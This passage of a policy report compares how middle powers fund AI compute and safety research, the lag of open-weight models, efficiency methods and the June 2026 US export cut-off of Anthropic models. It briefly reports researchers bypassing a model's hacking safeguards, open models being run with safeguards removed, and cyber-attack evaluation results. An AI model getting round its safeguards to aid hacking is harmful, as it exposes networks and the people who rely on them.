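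The EU's direct spending on AI safety looks tiny by comparison. In 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing dangerous models. But the EU also funds research on trustworthy AI through its general science programme, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks at their own expense. A country without such a law might need to spend more public money to get the same tests done. Low spending can therefore result from a choice to regulate rather than give grants, as well as from a lack of interest.

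France has put about €2.5 billion of its France 2030 investment plan into AI, covering research, training, computing and companies. Researchers can use the public supercomputer Jean Zay, near Paris, for free, as can start-ups that publish their results. France's AI security institute, INESIA, links existing public bodies and is not a new agency with a large budget. The €109 billion in investment that Macron announced could give France a great deal of compute, but the investors will decide who uses most of it.

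According to Chatham House, Germany's 2018 national AI strategy is part of a €5 billion federal package that includes training and research. Germany's best-known public supercomputer, Jupiter, cost about €500 million. The EU paid half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. Adding Jupiter to both the German and the European totals would count the EU's share twice. Germany's contribution to LawZero is unusual because it will pay for safety research at a foreign organisation.

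### Asia and Australia

In June 2025, South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI, and its lead strategist called for control of the whole system, from chips to applications, according to Chatham House. The government's AI budget for 2026 was about ₩10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the announced sum, but still about three times the 2025 budget and very large for a country of 52 million people. It pays for chips that companies and universities can use, as well as robots, training and public services. South Korea opened a safety institute in 2024 within a government research centre for electronics, but the headline figures do not show how much of the budget it receives.

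Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI through fiscal year 2030. The total includes subsidies, loans and investments, and a large part is meant for chip factories. The support reflects Japan's strength in chipmaking materials and machines more than a plan to own the most data centres. Japan also has an AI safety institute, which mainly writes guidance and coordinates testing across ministries.

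India publishes the clearest breakdown of this spending. Its cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion ($1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. Compute was to receive ₹45.6 billion (44%), more than 220 times the ₹0.2 billion (0.2%) planned for "safe and trusted AI". The government arranges access to privately owned chips instead of building one large national machine, and pays up to 40% of the price for start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. A subsidy like this is quicker to start and easier to stop than a public data centre, but users lose the discount if the government ends it.

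Singapore's spending is more balanced. It offered up to S$500 million for high-performance computing and S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, which also serves as its AI safety institute. In January 2026, it announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, with responsible AI and resource-efficient AI among the priorities. Those two priorities are close to what Yilmaz, Pisano and the advocates of small models want. The plan also covers training and industrial applications, so only part of the money counts as research spending.

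Australia's national AI plan of December 2025 provided A$29.9 million for a new AI safety institute but created no large public fund for compute. The government expects private companies to build most data centres, while researchers continue to use the public supercomputers in Canberra and Perth.

### What the plans leave out

A budget for compute usually pays for chips and buildings, but a working data centre also depends on parts that ministers rarely mention. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy and regulatory documents with their list of 137 elements in the AI supply chain. Four elements accounted for about a third of the references: public subsidies and state investment, bodies that set standards, rules about where data may be kept, and national or specialised datasets. About 46 of the 137 elements, or a third, did not appear in any of the documents.

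Liu and Turobov conclude that policymakers see the "finish line", meaning visible things such as language models and large investments, and tend to miss the materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment that make these possible. (Packaging joins finished chips to memory and to the board they sit on.) A country that overlooks these inputs may pay for chips and then wait for a networking part it had not considered. It may also fail to follow Leicht's advice to bargain with a bottleneck, because it doesn't realize that a company it owns makes such a part.

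The areas governments write about in their policies also differ from the areas where they are established. India's policies name eight elements related to talent, for example, but this does not mean that India has an established position in all eight. Japan's policies emphasise equipment, which fits the country's industry, while Malaysia's concentrate on expanding chip fabrication. According to Liu, Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world market for assembling and testing chips from 1% to 8% in ten years. It may miss that target, but it would be expanding an industry it already has.

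By contrast, Liu argues that South Korea, Britain and the European Union generally aim to build every layer at home and treat any dependence as a weakness. Liu thinks this can turn ordinary trade into a weapon. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. The example supports Liu's warning about broken supply chains, but it can also support building at home, since South Korea reduced a dependence that Japan had used against it. However, South Korea did this for only a few chemicals, which is much easier than doing it for a whole industry.

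The Cambridge comparison records what government strategies mention, not how much money they commit. A single mention of helium counts the same as a mention of data centres backed by C$1 billion. The comparison is therefore most useful for finding omissions, and it cannot show whether a government has underfunded something its strategy mentions.

### Whether any country has chosen research instead

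None of these ten governments has chosen research on reliable AI in place of compute. Australia looks closest on paper, because its 2025 plan had new money for a safety institute and no comparable fund for compute. But the institute's A$29.9 million is too little to be an alternative national strategy, and Australia wants private investors to build the compute. Singapore has the best claim to a research-led plan, but it also pays for compute. Britain recently gave its AI Security Institute a larger funding increase than its Sovereign AI Unit, but it had already promised a twentyfold expansion of public compute. Governments that fund this research treat it as an addition to compute, and most of its advocates in Canada present it the same way.

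Budgets reflect prices as well as priorities. At an assumed C$4 per chip-hour, Canada's extra C$700 million would buy 175 million chip-hours, enough to run about 20,000 chips for a year. The extra C$50 million for its safety institute would employ about 33 researchers for five years at C$300,000 each a year. A government that valued the two equally might still spend far more on chips, because a useful quantity of them costs more than a useful number of researchers. It is therefore better to compare what the next C$50 million would achieve in each place. It could add about 33 projects to the 670 or so that the Compute Access Fund can already support, or double the increase that the strategy gives the safety institute.

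Spending figures don't show whether compute or reliability research would do more good. It is also too early to judge by results, because much of the compute has not been built and the oldest AI security institutes opened only in 2023. Evaluating individual programs would be easier than waiting to judge whole strategies. Canada could compare the companies that received computing subsidies with similar companies that applied and were turned down. Britain could compare the 60 alignment projects it funded with the 41 it shortlisted but did not fund.

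## Whether efficiency research can make up for a lack of compute

All ten governments will have far less compute than the leading American companies, whatever they decide about research. Pisano and Yilmaz and colleagues hope that better methods can make up some of the difference. How much a country needs to make up depends on what it loses by using AI that is a few months behind the best.

### How far behind the free models are

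A country with no frontier developer can still download the best open-weight models, so it need not fall further behind the frontier than those models do. Analysts usually measure this lag in time, by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A defence ministry that refuses to run Chinese models is therefore about six months behind instead of three.

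Stricter tests give longer lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, but they treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was clearly better. When they required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked only two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, so developers cannot tune their models to them. American companies also keep some of their strongest models private. The estimates of three and four months are therefore probably too low.

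The lag also varies by task. The table compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with two closed American models. The percentage scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Task | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
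| Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Moving a program to another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score so high on the mathematics and science questions that these tests barely separate them. GLM-5.2 falls far behind on hacking and on rewriting a program in another programming language. The rewriting test is the only one in the table that is not public. Open-weight models also trail by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

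The lag shows no steady trend. Edwards and Emberson's figure of four months is slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found for 2023 to October 2025. But for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Some of the change in the gap comes simply from time passing between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind 29 days later. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes longer cycles in which open models fall behind at the start of each new era of AI and then catch up. On its combined score, Meta's Llama 2 got 40 against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by the end of 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o. By Epoch AI's measure,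 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, so a change of one or two months is not unusual.

### What a lag costs

A six-month lag does not matter if the older model already does the job. A clinic whose model drafts good letters gains little from one that can also prove theorems. Most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. This ranking exaggerates their popularity, because most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter, as Ho (2026) points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Still, many customers chose a cheaper model when a better one was available.

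The saving can be large. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress on the test. For a tax office that sends millions of routine letters, a price difference of that size matters more than having a model that is a few months more advanced.

A lag in months is also an imperfect measure of what a country misses. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue that a middle power's strategy should depend on the frontier premium and the speed of progress. When models improve quickly, even a short lag can mean a big difference in ability. The average gap that Edwards and Emberson measured in early 2026 was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

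A lag does the most harm in cyber defence, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. The developer of a new closed model can monitor users and block attackers, so defenders with access have some time to make repairs first. A few months later, an open-weight model reaches the same level, and attackers can run it with the safeguards removed. AISI estimates the defenders' head start at four to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a similar figure for October. A country that has only open-weight models gets no head start, because its defenders receive each new tool on the same day as the attackers.

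Kimi K3 is substantially less capable at cyberattacks than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models ran code of their choice, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result applies more to small, neglected networks than to well-guarded ones.

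Attackers do not always need the best model either. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaw each fix repaired and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A frontier model would not solve this problem by itself, because software makers also have to deliver their updates faster, which any country can encourage.

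Most public offices could therefore use a six-month-old model, but the teams that protect power grids, banks and government networks have a strong reason to want the newest one. A country needs much less access to frontier models if only these teams use them than if the whole economy does.

### Better algorithms and fewer digits

Efficiency research can lower the compute a country needs to train or run a model of a given quality. The largest gains so far came from better algorithms. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's models, processes all the words in a passage together during training, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. Developers later found that, with the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text did better than the large models they had been building.

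*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years, while developers used 10 million times as much computing power. This averages about a 2.5-fold increase in efficiency and a fivefold increase in computing power each year.

The paper also found that most of the gains depend on scale. At 2023 levels of compute, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of the gains it reconstructs, and both save proportionally more compute in large models than in small ones. The 88% is on a logarithmic scale because efficiency gains multiply. If that share applied to the whole 10,000-fold gain, a developer who had only ever built tiny models would have gained the remaining 12%, which is 10<sup>0.48</sup>, or about threefold.

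A middle power is not in such a bad position, since it has far more compute than the pioneers had. But each new method may help it less than it helps the leader. The paper's result relies on extrapolation, and the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison, so 2.5-fold a year is a rough average.

Lowering numerical precision is a simpler way to save computing power. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Rounding it to 8 bits halves the memory a model needs and lets many chips calculate faster. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and reproduced the company's published results on two tests. But these savings soon run out, because a developer can go from 16 bits to 8 and perhaps to 4, but can't keep halving the number every year for a decade.

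### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, the training of one model on the output of a better one, helps followers more than leaders, because leaders have no better model to learn from. It also needs little data. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while the Swiss team used 15 trillion to train Apertus.

Ho describes versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that developers trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems. A version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 94%, and one with only 1.5 billion still scored 84%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores fell much faster, from 72% for R1 to 62% for the larger Qwen and 34% for the smaller one. A small model can evidently learn one skill without the broad knowledge of the larger model it was trained on.

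Ho thinks distillation probably reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold across a wide range of tasks, but does not remove it. Followers also need compute to train their models by trial and error on problems, which training on answers copied from other models cannot fully replace.

It is unclear how much distillation explains the success of Chinese models. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that it contributed little to Kimi K3, and that the model's strength comes from careful work on data, algorithms and training tasks. According to The Decoder, a news site, Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. But the results fit both accounts, because a model that had copied answers might struggle with long attacks, and so might one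 whose developer lacked the computing power to give it enough practice.

The answer matters to middle powers because a company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning or selling only to selected customers. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares the frontier and the open models to two ends of a rubber band, which the leaders stretch until the open models spring forward within months. Späth expects this to continue only as long as others can cheaply replicate what the leaders do. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a future in which the leaders block distillation and keep their methods secret, and the frontier premium becomes very large. A country that had planned to rely on free models would then have little time to find an alternative.

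### How long catching up takes

A short calculation shows what efficiency can do for a country with few chips. Define

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency.

Efficiency here means how much useful training a developer gets from each unit of compute. Suppose a country has 1/*R* of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, and its effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. After *t* years it has *G*<sup>*t*</sup>/*R* times the leader's present effective compute. It reaches the leader's present level when that equals 1, which takes

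*t* = ln *R* / ln *G* years.

The first two rows of the table use illustrative inputs. The other rows use the estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and Emberson's figure that world computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Leader's advantage (*R*) | Yearly growth (*G*) | What the growth assumes | Years to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | Illustrative | 4.2 |
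| 100 | 12 | Illustrative | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | Better algorithms, no new chips | 5.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | Better algorithms, and compute grows as fast as the world's | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8.3 | The same, with a tenfold disadvantage | 1.1 |

Growth in compute may slow down. The new capacity that companies add is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the total eventually grows at that rate, a country with a hundredth of the leader's compute will need 2.5 years instead of 2.2.

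The Swiss model Apertus allows a rough check of the formula. The data behind Edwards and Emberson's comparison includes speculative estimates of the compute used to train two American models released shortly before Apertus. By these estimates, GPT-5 used about ten times as much compute as Apertus, and xAI's Grok 4 about 75 times as much. At a growth rate of 8.3 times a year, the formula puts Apertus 1.1 years behind GPT-5 and two years behind Grok 4. Magnolfi estimated a lag of about two years. The agreement is partly luck, since the Swiss team also skipped a stage of training that the American companies used.

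The formula overestimates the lag of the Chinese companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Ho. A tenfold disadvantage should put a developer about 13 months behind, but the best open-weight models have a measured lag of three to eight months. At the same growth rate, a lag of that length corresponds to only a two- to fourfold disadvantage. Distillation and copied methods probably explain much of the difference between the predicted and measured lags, and tests that overstate the abilities of open-weight models may explain some of the rest.

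### Why published gains leave the gap unchanged

The leader can also use efficiency methods once they are published. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the country has 1, and a university publishes a method that doubles efficiency. The leader now has the equivalent of 200 units and the country has 2. The country can train a better model than before, but the leader is still 100 times ahead. If the method yields larger gains with more compute, the gap may grow. For example, a twentyfold gain for the leader and a fivefold gain for the country would raise the ratio from 100 to 400.

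Advocates and critics of efficiency research often disagree because they have different goals in mind. One goal is to make a fixed ability cheaper, and published research serves that very well. A hospital that summarizes patient records, for example, needs the same quality next year at a lower cost. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The other goal is to catch up with the leader, and published research does little for that if the leader reads the same papers.

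A country that buys no new chips reaches the leader's present level after five years through better algorithms alone. If the leader's compute grows 3.3-fold a year over that time, its advantage in compute rises from 100-fold to about 39,000-fold. The country's hospitals then have far better AI than they started with, but its laboratories are further from the frontier than they were.

### Secret methods, special hardware and narrow models

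If a country found a way to make training ten times as efficient and kept it secret, it would save about 1.1 years at a growth rate of 8.3 times a year. But secrets do not last long in AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

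The country would also have to find the method before the leaders did. Ho acknowledges that a shortage of chips can push developers to try risky ideas that save compute, as it did at DeepSeek. But the leaders can test more ideas, since most of their spending on compute already goes to experiments. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Secrecy would also be a poor fit for universities, because their researchers build careers on publishing.

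Special hardware would be harder to copy than an algorithm. Britain's ARIA, which also funds Safeguarded AI, has a £42 million programme, Scaling Compute, to fund alternatives to conventional digital chips. It aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of more than 1,000. One recipient, Normal Computing, finished designing a test chip in 2025 that uses random electrical noise to do part of the calculation. Nobody has trained a leading model on hardware from the programme, and a test chip would need much more development to become a product that competes with Nvidia's.

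Even complete success would not give Britain a thousandfold advantage. A company that made such chips would want to sell them to Google and Microsoft, which could buy far more than the British government could. Britain could restrict exports, but the company would then lose its largest customers and might move abroad. There are better reasons to fund the work. Cheap chips would lower costs for every British user, and a British supplier would earn money and give the country control of a supply bottleneck, which it could use in negotiations. Pisano's proposal for Canada depends on the same reasons. The £42 million budget is also small compared with the £750 million that Britain has promised for a single conventional supercomputer.

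Narrow models are the most promising option, because a country doesn't need to match the leader at everything. Ho thinks a developer who cares only about specific abilities can cut compute by much more than tenfold. In the Qwen experiment, distillation cut the compute needed severalfold on science questions but more than a hundredfold on mathematics. A model that translates administrative documents for the Swiss canton of Ticino doesn't have to write software or design proteins, and a leading company has little reason to assign its best researchers to the canton's vocabulary.

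Specialising only works for tasks that stay the same as frontier models improve. A model that sorts X-rays can keep doing so for years, but one that detects attacks on a bank needs to improve whenever the attackers do. General models may also become cheap enough to replace specialised ones. Before paying for a narrow model, a health ministry could require it to match the best general model's accuracy on the ministry's own records, at a tenth of the running cost and on a machine the hospital owns. The ministry could test this within months, without needing to know who leads in AI.

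## Whether access to foreign models can be relied on

A model that is a few months old is good enough for most public offices, as long as they can keep using it. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two American models within hours, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite lessons from this, partly because they describe the government's order differently.

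### The order and its reversal

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April, the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own systems. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among these countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

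On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, for vetted partners, had fewer. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

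Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but at the government's request only a small group could use it, which The Stack put at 20. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, as Quartz (2026) reported.

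| Model | Who went without it | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | 12 June | From 26 June |
| Mythos 5 | Foreign partners | 12 June | Still under discussion on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | 26 June | 9 July |
| Anthropic's other models | Nobody | | |

Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Leicht's statement that the government "shut down Fable 5" describes the effect of that order. Foreign customers lost the newest models but could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had previously offered as its best model for general use. The order named Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, the version that foreign partners had been promised ten days earlier. It is unclear whether those partners could keep using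 Mythos Preview.

The controls affected Americans and foreigners equally only for the first two weeks. American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, but when the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its international partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How export controls reach a model on the internet

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can also apply to sharing within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export.

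Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

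It is hard to say what Anthropic exports when someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, because the model's weights stay in the data centre and only the answer is sent. The Commerce Department treated this as a "release" of the model, although in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over such use.

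The government could argue that access amounts to release because a user who asks enough questions can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, showing a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, but that did not settle whether it had the power to impose them.

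Legal doubt about the order makes little difference to a foreign hospital, because Anthropic obeyed it the same evening despite thinking it disproportionate. Even if a court had eventually agreed with the company, the hospital would have needed another model by Monday.

A hosted model stays in its supplier's data centre, so the supplier can cut off all access at once. Controls on chips work more slowly, since buyers keep the chips they already have, and are easier to evade, since smugglers can route chips through third countries. After the United States tightened controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

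Companies can also usually read the chip rules before they take effect. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports by country and added the weights of advanced closed models to the export control list. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A ministry can plan around a published rule, even a harsh one, but not around a confidential letter to a foreign supplier.

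Neither kind of control can recall an open-weight model, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

### The rules since June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its new foreign partners. According to Reddy (2026), *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review of new models. Under the review, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

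The White House completed the framework in August and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that this left American allies guessing at the rules. Nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

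The scheme may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. Two people told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to decide which companies get early access, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

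Foreign customers can buy what American companies have released to the public, but they do not know the rules for access to unreleased or restricted models. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. China is not a sure alternative either, because its government is also tightening control over model releases (Li 2026, *AI's new gatekeepers*).

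### A warning or a brief disruption

Winter-Levy and colleagues see the events of June as a warning that much of the world depends on the "whims of the U.S. government". They expect tighter restrictions if AI advances quickly and the best models become much better than the free ones, because security agencies will want to limit who can use systems with far greater military value than Mythos. Leicht adds that the U.S. government was worried about cybersecurity at home and barely considered its allies. That makes the problem harder for diplomats, because it is easier to negotiate over a policy aimed at their country than one that affects it by accident.

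The way officials made the decision supports this reading. No other department formally reviewed the order, and the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). When Lutnick restored the approved organisations' access to Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

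The episode can also be read as a short disruption that American commercial interests ended. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, a valuation above $900 billion and plans to sell shares to the public. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published the day the controls ended, warned that such limits could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. The controls also protected little, since several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests.

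Commercial pressure probably contributed to the reversal, but the official reason, given by Lutnick, was progress on security. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. The reversal therefore shows that a company can satisfy Washington's concerns, but it doesn't show that Washington will always put sales first.

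The June 2026 case was also unusually mild. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any hospital or ministry could have depended on it yet, and older models remained available. An order against a model that public services had used for a year would do much more damage. Even an 18-day interruption is long for an essential service, since cloud contracts commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year.

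The next order might also last longer. American companies and agencies, including the National Security Agency, lost access in June, so the government had strong domestic reasons to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare controls on their access. Such controls would let Americans keep their access under the next order, which would remove much of the pressure to lift it.

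### What each investment would have done

Governments can prepare for a cut-off by paying for domestic compute, negotiating access or employing people who can test and adapt models. The table compares the effect each would have had in June with its effect in a much worse case, in which the US government blocked every American hosted model for a year.

| Investment | June 2026 | All American hosted models blocked for a year |
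|---|---|---|
| Sovereign compute without a strong model | No immediate help | A place to run a substitute |
| Sovereign compute with an open-weight model | A substitute for ordinary work | The main substitute, up to the limit of its capacity |
| Access agreement | No protection from the order | Possibly an exemption |
| Research and testing body | Advice on which remaining model to use | Help to choose, test and adapt a substitute, if there is one to run |

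#### Sovereign compute

In June, a data centre with no strong model would still have run weather forecasts and research, but it would not have replaced Fable 5. Hosting the American model at home would not have helped either. The licence requirement covered transfers to any destination and within any country, so a copy of Mythos 5 on servers in Lyon would probably have needed a licence too.

The same data centre becomes much more useful once engineers load an open-weight model onto it. The model would be some months behind the frontier, but it could draft letters, summarise records and write ordinary software for as long as the machines worked. Kimi K2.7's results on the Amazon tests suggest that it could also have done some routine security work. The country would need to download and test the model beforehand, since developers might withdraw it during a wider dispute.

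Capacity would be the main limit. Suppose a country's hospitals and ministries normally send American suppliers enough work to keep 20,000 chips busy at peak times, and the national computer has 5,000 chips, slightly fewer than Britain's Isambard-AI. At peak times, the national computer could handle at most a quarter of that work, and only if researchers gave up all their time on it. Ministers would have to decide in advance whether hospitals or tax offices came first.

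#### An access agreement

Anthropic's foreign partners had something close to an access agreement. The company had vetted them and worked with the US government for several weeks before admitting them. This did not protect their access to Mythos 5, because a contract cannot oblige a company to break the law.

An agreement with the US government might do more, by putting a country's hospitals and power companies on the next list of exemptions. But good relations in general did not secure such exemptions in June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while the restrictions were in force. A useful agreement would have to mention access to models explicitly, and the US government could still suspend it in an emergency.

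Agreements are better at making an interruption less disruptive. A ministry could require its supplier to keep an older model available and to switch the ministry's work to it automatically. That would have been enough for almost every user in June, and would have cost far less than a data centre.

#### A research and testing body

Britain has one of the world's strongest testing bodies, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). British users still lost access to the model when everyone else did.

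Testers could also have helped by checking whether the danger was real, running Amazon's method on weaker models as Anthropic did, or by examining the safeguards. America's CAISI examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them very strong, which may have helped to end the controls. A foreign institute might shorten a future cut-off if Washington trusted its results, though Lutnick did not wait for a technical review before he acted.

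The other was to make switching models safe. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company that switches may have to repeat its validation and check its duties to customers and regulators. For example, engineers at a hospital that uses an American model to summarise patient records could connect an open-weight model in a day, but they would not know whether it leaves out drug allergies. A testing team with 500 records and correct summaries could compare three candidates, reject one that misses allergies, and adapt the better of the other two to the hospital's forms. If the team had done this before the cut-off, the hospital could switch at once instead of having to choose between an untested model and none.

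Even a skilled team needs a model to test and machines to run it on. If a country has no usable weights when access ends, its researchers cannot train a good substitute in time. Excluding data gathering, the larger version of Switzerland's Apertus needed at least 61 days of computing, more than three times the length of the June cut-off.

None of these investments would have replaced Mythos 5 for the defenders who needed the newest model. Only a country's own frontier model, such as the one a joint project would try to build, could do that. For the next few years, the defenders' best protection is to find and repair as many flaws as they can while they have access.

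## What reliability and interpretability research can deliver, and the compute it needs

To tell a hospital which model to switch to, a testing team must be able to measure whether a model is dependable. Most published scores are a poor guide to this because they report a model's average success rate when it tries each task once.

### Why a good average is not enough

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

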